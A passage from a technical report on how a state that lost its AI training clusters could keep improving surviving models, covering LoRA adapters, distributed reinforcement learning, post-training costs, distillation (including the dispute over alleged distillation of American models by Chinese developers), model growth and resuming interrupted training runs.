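Memory is a bigger obstacle. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the chips must hold the full training state, at 14 bytes per parameter, and the gradient, at about two more. The example model therefore needs 16 TB, which takes fifteen servers of eight H200 chips, not counting memory for the intermediate results of the calculation. Two such servers are enough to run the model with 16-bit weights.

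#### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removes most of this extra memory. The engineer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, beside them. Most of a network's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant that scales the adapter's effect. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, B might have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so it can be added to W, but training only adjusts the numbers in B and A. The shared dimension, 16 here, is the adapter's rank. A higher rank lets the adapter represent more complicated changes. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

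The table works out the memory for this one matrix, with frozen weights at two bytes and trained ones at 16.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 67,108,864 | 262,144 |
| Memory for the frozen matrix | None | 134 MB |
| Memory for the trained parameters | 1,074 MB | 4 MB |
| Total | 1,074 MB | 138 MB |

LoRA trains 256 times fewer parameters in this case but cuts memory use only about eightfold, because the frozen matrix still has to fit in memory. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-3, with up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters but only three times less memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a memory requirement of more than 560 GB for full fine-tuning and 145 GB with LoRA, of which the frozen weights take up 140 GB.

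Adapters with 0.4 percent as many parameters as the example model would need about 64 GB of memory. Together with the frozen weights, they would just fit on two H200 servers, and a third server would leave room for intermediate results.

LoRA also saves about a third of the computation. Ordinary training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these calculate how to change the weight, and LoRA skips them for nearly all weights. The finished adapters are small enough to send over a poor connection. One server can keep many of them in memory beside a single copy of the model, so a state short of chips could offer legal, medical and coding versions from the same machines.

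#### When an adapter is enough

An adapter can store only a limited amount of new information. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned just as well, provided it was applied to every layer. On larger datasets, learning slowed once the adapter ran out of capacity, which happened earlier at lower ranks. LoRA is therefore poorly suited to teaching a model a whole new field from billions of words of text.

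*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) found that full fine-tuning did much better than LoRA on smaller datasets too. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a few thousand conversations in which an assistant follows a set procedure, such as handling an insurance claim. Raising LoRA's rank from 32 to 128 barely helped. In its fine-tuning tests, Thinking Machines Lab mostly measured how well the model predicted the next token, while the later study had another AI model grade whole conversations, where one wrong step can spoil the result. A state that needs agents for long procedures should therefore test an adapter on the full task before relying on it.

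For reinforcement learning, the evidence favors adapters more clearly. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full training on math problems even at rank 1, and the 2026 review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* reports similar results from other teams. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that the training provides little information, since an attempt marked right or wrong supplies only about one bit, however long it is. One of its runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which supplied about 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter had 3 million parameters. The lab's reinforcement-learning tests used models with 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over fully to a frontier model.

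### Learning from the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to check the results, such as math problems with known answers or programs with tests, whereas fine-tuning needs correct responses to copy. The model makes several attempts at each task, and software scores them. The training program then subtracts the group's average from each score and adjusts the model's weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The updated model then attempts the next tasks.

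In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at problems are independent of each other, like users' questions, so servers in different cities can run them. Only the weight updates need closely linked chips. The servers can also keep working with weights that are a few updates old, so a slow network doesn't have to delay training.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) tested this arrangement over the open internet. Prime Intellect, the company behind the paper, ran the weight updates on its own training cluster. Volunteers around the world, who could join or leave at any time, made the attempts on whatever machines they had. The model had 32 billion parameters, and the experiments lasted two weeks. The attempts used about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates.

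The system worked, but the model improved little. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 64.8 to 64.9 percent, and its score on a programming test rose from 66.1 to 67.8. Jaghouar and colleagues blame the starting model, QwQ-32B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B was also less stable in training than a similar model without that history, and they suspect that each further round makes a model harder to train. An owner who kept only the finished version of a model might face the same difficulty, so the base model is worth backing up too.

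Sending new weights to the volunteers was slow, with each 62 GB update taking 14 minutes. At that speed, the example model's 2 TB would take seven and a half hours. Newer systems send only the weights that changed, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this cuts traffic by a factor of about 100 without losing any information.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the method at nearly the scale of the example model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion parameters. It first continued pretraining on code and then applied reinforcement learning, with clusters in the United States and Europe making the attempts. The clusters fetched each update, only a few gigabytes, from ordinary cloud storage. Training continued even when some of the services that ran the model or its test environments failed, in some cases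 completely, which would be valuable to a state under attack.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test of programming tasks, up from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. The test favors Composer somewhat, because it draws on the work of Cursor's engineers and Composer's training imitated the company's product. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench, a public test, where the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, Composer scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Kimi K2.5's developer reports for its model.

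Several smaller experiments support this. *TensorHub* (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 16 chips in one data center while 8 chips in another made the attempts, and each training step took about a minute. *ECHO-2* (2026) tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters over long-distance connections and found that quality was about the same as with ordinary methods. *AuroraRL* (2026) is designed to combine new and old types of chip in different regions, which would suit an owner working with whatever chips survived.

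All these systems still update the weights in a well-connected cluster, though it can be small. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a 106-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained in a single cluster of 512 H200 chips over two months, including trial runs. During reinforcement learning, 16 servers updated the weights and 44 generated the model's attempts at tasks. In principle, those 44 could have been outside the cluster.

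INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0 percent on AIME 2025 and 69.3 on a programming test. GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer had made from the same base model, scored 82.0 and 61.5. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when the reinforcement learning run ended. The gains didn't come from reinforcement learning alone, because Prime Intellect had first fine-tuned the base model on more than 200 billion tokens, many of them written by DeepSeek's stronger R1.

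Besides hardware for the model, such a run needs problems with checkable answers and computers to check them. Prime Intellect had tens of thousands of these problems and ran more than 4,000 isolated test environments at once for its programming tasks. Cursor's environments ran on ordinary processors in four regions. An attack that destroyed the problem sets or the computers that check answers would stop the training even if every AI chip survived. Spreading the attempts over many sites puts a current copy of the weights at each one, which makes theft easier.

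### What post-training costs

The best-known low figure for the cost of improving an existing model comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which turned its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The run cost $294,000 and used 512 H800 chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, which takes the cost from DeepSeek's 2025 paper in Nature. Training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, according to Willison's *DeepSeek v3*. Post-training R1 therefore cost about 5 percent as much as training V3. At the same hourly price, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on 512 chips.

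These figures leave out most of the work. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* points out that the V3 figure covers only chip time for the main run, and it estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. The R1 figure also excludes trial runs. If those took more than 91 percent of the computing, as they did in Olmo 3's post-training, R1 would have cost over $3 million in all.

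Developers have since used much more compute for this stage. INTELLECT-3 is less than a sixth of the size of R1 but took up to 750,000 chip-hours, five times as many, although that total includes trial runs. DeepSeek said in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that post-training had used more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 chips.

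These figures weaken the claim that a state can keep improving its model with little compute after losing its clusters. Work that takes 200,000 chips one month would take 8,000 chips of the same type 25 months. In that time the state could repeat a 2025-style R1 run many times over, but it could not keep pace with a rival whose clusters were intact.

### How far DeepSeek carried one base model

DeepSeek's releases from December 2024 to December 2025 are public evidence of how long a base model stays useful. According to the company's release notes, R1, its May update and a March update of V3 all used the original V3 base and differed only in their post-training.

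DeepSeek then trained the base on about 840 billion more tokens for version 3.1, in August, mainly to help the model handle longer texts. For version 3.2, it added about 945 billion more while changing how the model uses earlier text, which reduced the computation needed to process long texts. Together the additions equal about 12 percent of the original 14.8 trillion tokens. At V3's original rate, training on them would take roughly 336,000 chip-hours, or 27 days on 512 chips.

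The largest single gain came early, between V3 and R1. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 solved 39.2 percent of AIME 2024 problems and R1 solved 79.8 percent. The table shows how later versions did in Prime Intellect's tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Released | Added pretraining | AIME 2025 (percent) | GPQA Diamond (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | None | 65.1 | 71.6 |
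| R1, May update | May 2025 | None | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| V3.2 | Late 2025 | About 1.8 trillion tokens | 84.7 | 81.4 |

The scores are only roughly comparable, because Prime Intellect tested the original R1 with different software. DeepSeek reported a larger rise for the May update, from 70.0 to 87.5 percent on AIME 2025. Both testers found substantial progress without any change to the base model.

Some of that progress relied on more computing per answer. DeepSeek said the May version wrote an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from 12,000. A state with few chips would therefore get fewer answers from the improved model.

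V3's history suggests that a good base model can support about a year of improvement with far less computing than training a new one would take. It doesn't show that the improvement could have continued indefinitely, and in 2026 DeepSeek moved to a much larger new model, V4-Pro. The company also had working clusters throughout, so it could run experiments that a state recovering from an attack might have to skip.

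### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts and training raises that to 80 percent. The trained model looks far more capable, but the base model would have a 99.4 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. To distinguish new ability from greater reliability, researchers count a problem as solved if any of a large number of attempts succeeds.

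Yue and colleagues ran this comparison in 2025 on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when both had a few attempts, but the base models did better when both had many. The training had apparently narrowed the range of approaches the models tried. The small amount of information the training supplies also fits this view. Thinking Machines Lab counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. At one bit per attempt, that is less than a megabyte. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also cites studies from 2026 in which reinforcement learning changed a model's internal representations less than fine-tuning did.

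Those last two points don't settle the question, because a small change can combine existing skills into something the model could not do before. Researchers at NVIDIA reported such a case in 2025. After an unusually long training run, their small model solved some problems that its base model had failed in every attempt. Cursor has more recent results from a far larger model, Composer 2. The model's average score and its best result from several attempts both rose during reinforcement learning, and Cursor concluded that the training had widened the range of problems the model could solve. But Cursor was measuring its own product, and the continued pretraining on code may have supplied abilities that reinforcement learning then brought out.

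The way the training works suggests that both sides are partly right. If every attempt at a task fails, all the scores are equal, and the training program has nothing to reinforce. Prime Intellect's software discards such tasks. A model can still improve in stages, because practice on easier tasks may help it occasionally succeed at a harder one, which then becomes useful for training. How far it can improve this way probably depends on both the base model and the supply of well-graded tasks.

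If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, a state left with only an old base model can keep advancing on scattered servers, though slowly. If it mainly draws out abilities the base model already has, the state will eventually reach that model's limits and need a large cluster to go further. Even then the training would be worthwhile. A model that succeeds in 80 percent of attempts instead of 5 percent needs one sixteenth as many attempts per success on average, so the state can complete many more tasks with its scarce chips.

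More pretraining can raise the limit somewhat. Cursor gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra training on code, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning scored higher after it. Extra pretraining takes more linked chips than training an adapter, and its returns diminish. On Cursor's main model, each equal drop in error took several times as much training as the one before.

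Before committing its chips, a state can test which tasks suit reinforcement learning by having the surviving base model attempt each of the most important ones several hundred times. Tasks the model occasionally solves are good candidates. For tasks it never solves, the state would need easier practice tasks, more pretraining or a stronger model.

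## Can a surviving model be used to train new ones?

A state that still has its best model can distill it, using it as the teacher to train a new student model. The student is usually much smaller, so it runs on machines that can't hold the teacher. At 4 bits, a student with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card. A workstation that generates at most 18 tokens a second with the trillion-parameter example model could generate up to 115 tokens a second with this student. The state could put students on office computers and hospital servers and keep its scarce AI chips for work that needs the teacher. It could also design the student for whichever type of chip it has left.

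### Training on text or on probabilities

The simplest form of distillation uses only text. The teacher answers a large set of questions, and engineers throw out the answers they can tell are wrong and fine-tune the student on the rest. Anyone who can send questions to a model can do this.

The owner of the weights can do more. At every step, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. A customer normally sees only the chosen token, but the owner can record all the probabilities and train the student to match them. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measure the student's error at each position as

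L = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. L is smallest when p(w) and q(w) are equal for every token.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was very" and the vocabulary has only three words. The last two columns show the target probability minus the student's, which is how strongly training pushes each word up or down.

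| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the teacher's probabilities | Push if the teacher's text says "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| salty | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The student's error here is 1.18, and the lowest it can reach is 0.90. Training on the teacher's probabilities leaves the student's probability for "good" unchanged because it is already right. Training on text lowers it only because the teacher happened to write "hot" this time. These chance effects average out over many sentences, so training on text eventually leads to the same result but requires more text.

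Training a student model to match the surviving model's probabilities works most directly when both models divide text into the same tokens. A state that uses another developer's open-weight model as the student may therefore have to train it on text generated by the surviving model instead.

### Letting the teacher grade the student

A student trained only on the teacher's text is never trained on its own mistakes. In use, it may make an early error that the teacher would not have made, and must then continue from text unlike any in its training. The problem is worst in long answers.

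In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores every token of it. The penalty for a token is ln q − ln p, where q is the student's probability for that token and p is the teacher's. In the soup example, the penalty is ln(0.4/0.1), or 1.39, if the student generates "salty", and −0.69 if it generates "hot". A negative penalty counts as a reward. The teacher only has to process the student's text, which is much faster than generating its own.

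Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a small student model that treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher model penalized the phrases where the student's reasoning began to go wrong. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier text. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single bad score.

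Developers often use both methods in turn. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trains its small models on text from larger ones, which teaches them basic reasoning. It then has the small models write their own answers and trains them to match a larger model's probabilities on those answers.

### What small students have learned

DeepSeek published six student models along with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning existing open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, for two or three passes over 800,000 samples. The student with 14 billion parameters, about 2 percent as many as R1, scored 69.7 percent on AIME 2024. The one with 7 billion scored 55.5 percent, and R1 itself scored 79.8 percent. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the students did better than small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.

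The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has a more controlled comparison. Alibaba took one 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on text from larger models and continued training it in two ways.

| Training | AIME 2024 (percent) | GPQA Diamond (percent) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
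| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On one server with eight chips, the reinforcement learning would take 93 days and the distillation about nine. Alibaba also measured the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left that share at 90 percent, while distillation raised it to 93.3 percent. This suggests that a teacher can supply approaches the student would not find alone, but the difference is only one problem out of 30.

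Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment in 2025 with a similar model. Training on 400,000 of a teacher's answers brought the student to 60 percent on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70 percent with about 77,000 more questions. The lab estimated that reaching 70 percent by training on the teacher's answers alone would have taken about 2 million questions in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation. It made that estimate by extending a trend line, so the true saving could be smaller.

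In another of the lab's tests, a model learned mathematics through 70 steps of reinforcement learning. The lab then used that model to teach a fresh copy of the base model it had started from, and the copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into searching for good approaches, and copying them afterward takes little computing. A state that later trained a new base model could pass many of its old model's skills on to the new one without repeating the search.

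More recent work has further reduced the computing required. In *Lightning OPD*, Wu, Han and Cai calculate the teacher's probabilities in advance, so the teacher doesn't have to run while the student trains. Their 8-billion-parameter student reached 69.9 percent on AIME 2024 in 30 chip-hours, less than four hours on one server. A state could run the teacher at one site and send the stored results to another. The method works properly only if the same teacher also wrote the student's earlier training text.

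All these costs leave out training the teacher, which a state with surviving weights has already paid for.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

The students above started from pretrained base models. A state could also use its teacher during pretraining by having the student match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text. Busbridge and colleagues tested when this is worthwhile. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and derived a formula that predicts the student's error to within about 1 percent.

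"Distillation Scaling Laws" reports that distillation produces a better student than ordinary training with the same computing power if a teacher already exists and the computing budget is below a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Above the threshold, ordinary training does at least as well, because the student can learn everything it has room for directly from the text, while an imperfect teacher limits what it learns. If the developer first has to train a teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is better at any budget.

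A state that has lost its clusters but kept its model weights has a teacher model and little computing power, so it meets both conditions for distillation. But the experiments used small models and measured how well they predicted English web text, so the thresholds may not hold for frontier models or for skills such as programming.

The best available model may also be too strong to teach a small student well. In these experiments, improving the teacher helped the student only up to a point, after which the student got worse because it could no longer imitate the teacher well. Medium-sized older models are therefore worth backing up, as they may teach small students better than the state's best model does.

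### What a student costs

Suppose a state trains a 32-billion-parameter student from an open-weight base model. The teacher is the example model, which uses 50 billion parameters per token. It generates 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 8 billion tokens in total, and the student trains on them three times. The table uses DeepSeek's serving speed, adjusted for the example model, and the efficiency of Olmo 3's pretraining.

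| Step | FLOP | Time on one server with eight H800 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the answers | 2 × 50 billion × 8 billion = 8 × 10²⁰ | 15 days |
| Student trains on them | 6 × 32 billion × 24 billion = 4.6 × 10²¹ | 21 days |

The teacher does 15 percent of the arithmetic but takes about 40 percent of the time, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. At DeepSeek's speed, ten servers could finish the whole job in about four days, but they would take somewhat longer because DeepSeek achieved that speed on large groups of linked servers.

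Distilling from the start of pretraining costs far more. Busbridge and colleagues add the teacher's work to the student's, which for a surviving teacher comes to roughly

FLOP = 6 × S × D + 2 × T × D

where S and T are the parameters that the student and the teacher use per token, and D is the number of tokens. If the same student learned from 5.5 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 did, its own training would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the teacher would add 5.5 × 10²³. A hundred servers would need about 11 weeks, compared with seven for ordinary training on the same text. Distillation would save computing only if it let the student learn as much from about a third fewer tokens.

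When the student model is as large as its teacher, running the teacher adds one third to the training compute, so distillation reduces the total only if it cuts the number of training tokens by more than a quarter. Cutting tokens by half would reduce total compute by only a third, so a frontier-sized student would still need a large cluster.

### How much of the teacher gets through

A student seldom becomes better than its teacher, because it is trained to imitate the teacher. But Busbridge and colleagues found some students that predicted text better than their teachers, and *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) proposes a method meant to produce such students deliberately. That work tested small students, mainly on mathematics, so it gives little reason to expect a student to surpass a frontier model.

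Narrow skills transfer more easily than broad ones. VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters whose training included distillation, scored 94.3 percent on AIME 2026. But Raschka notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that it scored only 70.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, where several larger models scored above 80. Its developers did not train it to use tools or work as a programming agent. A small network can store fewer facts than a large one, however much it is taught. Thinking Machines Lab cites a 2023 study in which student models picked up a teacher's confident style without its accuracy. A state should therefore test a student model's factual accuracy before using it in a hospital.

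### The dispute over American models

The largest alleged distillation of a rival's models involves Chinese developers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It later accused Alibaba too. In October, the think tank SCSP put the total for the four companies at 44.8 million exchanges or more in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, but cautioned that nobody has independently verified the figures. MeriTalk reported that three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese developers in September.

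China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Moonshot has denied building its models this way. Outside researchers also questioned the evidence against its Kimi K3 and pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). CNAS's *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) notes that K3 has identified itself as Claude, and concludes that it trained on large amounts of Claude's output. The self-identification is weak evidence of such training, because conversations with Claude are also common on the public web.

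Anthropic alleges that Moonshot used at least 3.4 million exchanges with its models for distillation. At a generous 10,000 tokens each, these would total 34 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the text Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. That could matter a great deal in post-training, since the models distilled from R1 learned from only 800,000 samples. But it could not have replaced pretraining, for which Moonshot needed its own cluster. The real number of exchanges could be higher, because Anthropic counted only those it detected with its own models.

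Officials and insiders disagree about the overall effect of distillation. A Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, cites an American official's view that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that better engineering, algorithms and data also contributed. SCSP says that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of other factors. On an index that combines many tests, it scores K3 at 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. That gap fits the rule that student models stay behind their teachers, but K3's developer having fewer chips could also explain it.

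Unlike these companies, a state distilling its own surviving model could use the teacher's full probabilities and private reasoning, and nobody could close its accounts. Anthropic says its newer safeguards cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. However, the companies could switch to a better teacher whenever an American developer released one. SCSP reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. The state could improve its own teacher only as fast as its remaining hardware allowed.

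### Growing a larger model from a smaller one

A state may want a larger model to improve on the one that survived. Engineers can expand the surviving network instead of starting from random weights. The larger network at first behaves exactly like the old one, and they then continue training it so that the new parts learn something useful.

Developers can widen a network by duplicating a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it. If the unit's output is h and an outgoing weight is w, the two copies together contribute (w/2)h + (w/2)h = wh, the same as the original unit. They can deepen the network by inserting layers that initially leave the data passing through unchanged. They can also turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying parts of each layer several times and letting the copies diverge during training.

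Published experiments have found moderate savings from growing a new model out of a trained one. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), Du and colleagues stacked copies of a small trained model's layers to start a model with 7 billion parameters. It needed 194 billion tokens to reach the error that ordinary training reached with 300 billion. In 2023, a Chinese team grew FLM-101B from 16 billion parameters to 51 billion and then 101 billion in a single project. *Skywork-MoE* (2024), a paper on a mixture-of-experts model with 146 billion parameters, concludes that whether to grow a model or start afresh depends on the quality of the old checkpoint and the computing available for the new model. These models are all far smaller than today's frontier models, so it is uncertain whether the savings would carry over.

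Small models can also help train a larger existing one. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines an 8-billion-parameter model with two versions of a 4-billion-parameter one, from before and after reinforcement learning, to form a substitute teacher. Each training step took only 20 percent longer than with a single small teacher. If the method worked at larger sizes, a state could do its reinforcement learning on a small model and then transfer the gains to a large one.

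Training a large model takes as much memory when it is grown from a smaller one as when it is started from scratch. If a state expanded the example model fivefold, to 5 trillion parameters with 250 billion in use per token, the full training state and the gradient would take up 80 TB, which requires at least 71 servers of eight H200 chips each. At Olmo 3's efficiency, a hundred such servers would need almost three years to train the model on 15 trillion tokens. They would still need nearly two years if growth saved as large a share of the tokens as it did in Du and colleagues' experiment.

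## Can an interrupted training run be resumed elsewhere?

An owner with a recent copy of the full training state can continue an interrupted run on any cluster with enough memory. Fewer chips make the run slower, but the finished model should be about as good as the one the original cluster would have produced.

### Restarting from a full training state

Engineers load the weights and optimizer state onto the new chips and set the learning rate to the value its schedule had reached. They also restore the state of the random-number generator and the data loader's record of which text the run has already used. They then train for a few steps and check that the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, continues from its last logged value. A jump upward suggests that the optimizer state failed to load or that the learning rate is wrong. A sudden drop can mean that the run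 is repeating text the model has already been trained on.

When a training run resumes on unchanged hardware, its loss can be exactly the same as before the interruption. Wan and colleagues report this result for a model with 175 billion parameters that ByteDance trained on 2,080 chips for several days, with restarts along the way.

A state that has lost its largest cluster will rarely have another as large, so a resumed run will usually have fewer chips. With a tenth as many, each chip can process ten portions of text instead of one before each weight update. Each step then takes ten times as long but changes the weights in almost the same way, so the original learning-rate schedule still works.

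#### Fitting the files to a different number of chips

Each copy of the model is split across chips, with some holding slices of the same matrix and others holding different layers. Older software can reload the fragments that the chips save only if the model is split in the same way.

Current tools also record which part of which matrix each fragment contains, so a new chip can look up the pieces it needs. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), part of the most widely used training library, can save a model on one arrangement of chips and load it onto another. ByteDance's ByteCheckpoint does the same for the data loader, splitting or merging the text waiting in memory so that the run doesn't skip or repeat any.

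Wan and colleagues moved a 70-billion-parameter model from 2,400 chips to 4,800. Loading the weights and optimizer state took about a minute, or almost seven minutes with the data loader included. The reverse move took about two minutes in all. ByteDance's engineers had previously run a separate conversion job, which took 31 minutes on average.

*Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) describes the common file format that Microsoft's DeepSpeed library uses instead. For each matrix, the software writes one file with the 32-bit weights and two with Adam's running averages. A run in any arrangement can load these files, so engineers don't need a separate converter for every pair of arrangements. Converting and loading took 14 to 37 percent longer than an ordinary load. In a test with a small model, the team saved a checkpoint at step 100 and resumed it in ten other arrangements.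 At step 200, the losses ranged from 7.24 to 7.32, compared with 7.27 for the original.

#### Moving to another type of chip

Lian and colleagues attribute such small differences to the order in which chips add numbers, since each addition involves rounding. A different type of chip adds in a different order, so an exact match is impossible, but a loss curve this close is good enough.

The 32-bit master copy lets a run switch between the two common 16-bit number formats. But if the original cluster did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits and the new chips don't support 8-bit arithmetic, the run will need more memory and more time. Training also needs some chip-specific kernels that serving software does not include.

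Lian and colleagues tested only Nvidia chips, so their results are little evidence of whether a half-finished run can be moved to Google's or Huawei's chips. Engineers could check such a move by loading an older checkpoint on the new chips and repeating steps that the destroyed cluster had already completed. If the training loss matches the old logs for a few hundred steps, the new software is probably correct.

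### When only the weights survive

After an attack, all that remains of a run might be a copy of the weights, without the optimizer state, that developers had sent to another machine for testing.

Adam's two averages then start again from zero. With the settings that Lian and colleagues list, they mainly reflect the last 10 and 20 steps, so they should recover within about a hundred steps. Engineers would lower the learning rate during the recovery and then restore it. The delay should be negligible in a run of several hundred thousand steps. A 16-bit copy also lacks the extra precision of the master weights, which probably matters little, but a 4-bit copy would be a much worse starting point.

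Restarting is harder if the surviving weights come from a finished model. Developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training so that the model's weights settle. To teach the model much more, they have to raise the rate again, which researchers call re-warming. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied re-warming with a 410-million-parameter model.

Re-warming the learning rate raises the loss at first. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when a model trained on 300 billion tokens was trained further on the same collection of text, the loss rose by up to 0.1 and was slow to recover. With a different collection, it rose by 0.35. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) found that re-warming over more steps made the change smoother but had little effect on the final loss.

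For a short continuation, it may be better not to re-warm the learning rate. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) continued training a model from 8 trillion tokens for another 300 billion, and every form of re-warming it tested lowered accuracy. The best schedule started from the low learning rate at which the original training had ended. A state with few chips could use this approach to update an old model. In a long continuation, the model would probably learn too slowly at such a low rate.

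These experiments varied the learning rate, so they don't isolate the effect of the missing averages. Unlike a finished run, an interrupted run may still have had a high learning rate when the attack came. If so, the rate would need little re-warming, and the damage should be smaller than in these studies.

### How long the rest of the run takes

Suppose a run needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would take 100 days on the original cluster, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. An attack destroys the cluster on day 60, with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP still to do. The remaining time is

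T = (100 − 60 + a) / s

where a is the age of the newest surviving copy in days, and s is the speed of the new hardware as a fraction of the old.

| Newest offsite copy | Half the original speed | A tenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 80 days | 400 days | 11 years |
| One week old | 94 days | 470 days | 13 years |
| 30 days old | 140 days | 700 days | 19 years |
| None, so a fresh start | 200 days | 1,000 days | 27 years |

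Suppose an attack stops a training run after 60 days, and the replacement hardware is a tenth as fast. Resuming from an up-to-date copy of the run saves 600 days compared with starting again. Resuming from a week-old copy takes 70 days longer than that, because each lost day of work takes ten days to repeat.

Continuing the run at even a tenth of its original speed requires a substantial cluster. Stanford's Marin project is training an open model with 535 billion parameters on 11 racks, each with 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. It expects to use 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). At that rate per rack, the slower hardware in the example would be about 180 racks, or 13,000 chips. Marin's 11 racks would need 18 years to finish the remaining 40 percent of the example run.

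A government might find some of this capacity in public supercomputers. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a model of about one trillion parameters on shared European machines, whose slow links had made this seem unfeasible. But the length of a run also depends on how much text it processes, and a frontier run processes far more than most public projects can.

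The state can also move the run again whenever it gets more chips, since redistributing the files takes only minutes. If it doubled the slower hardware after 100 days, the run would finish in 250 days instead of 400.

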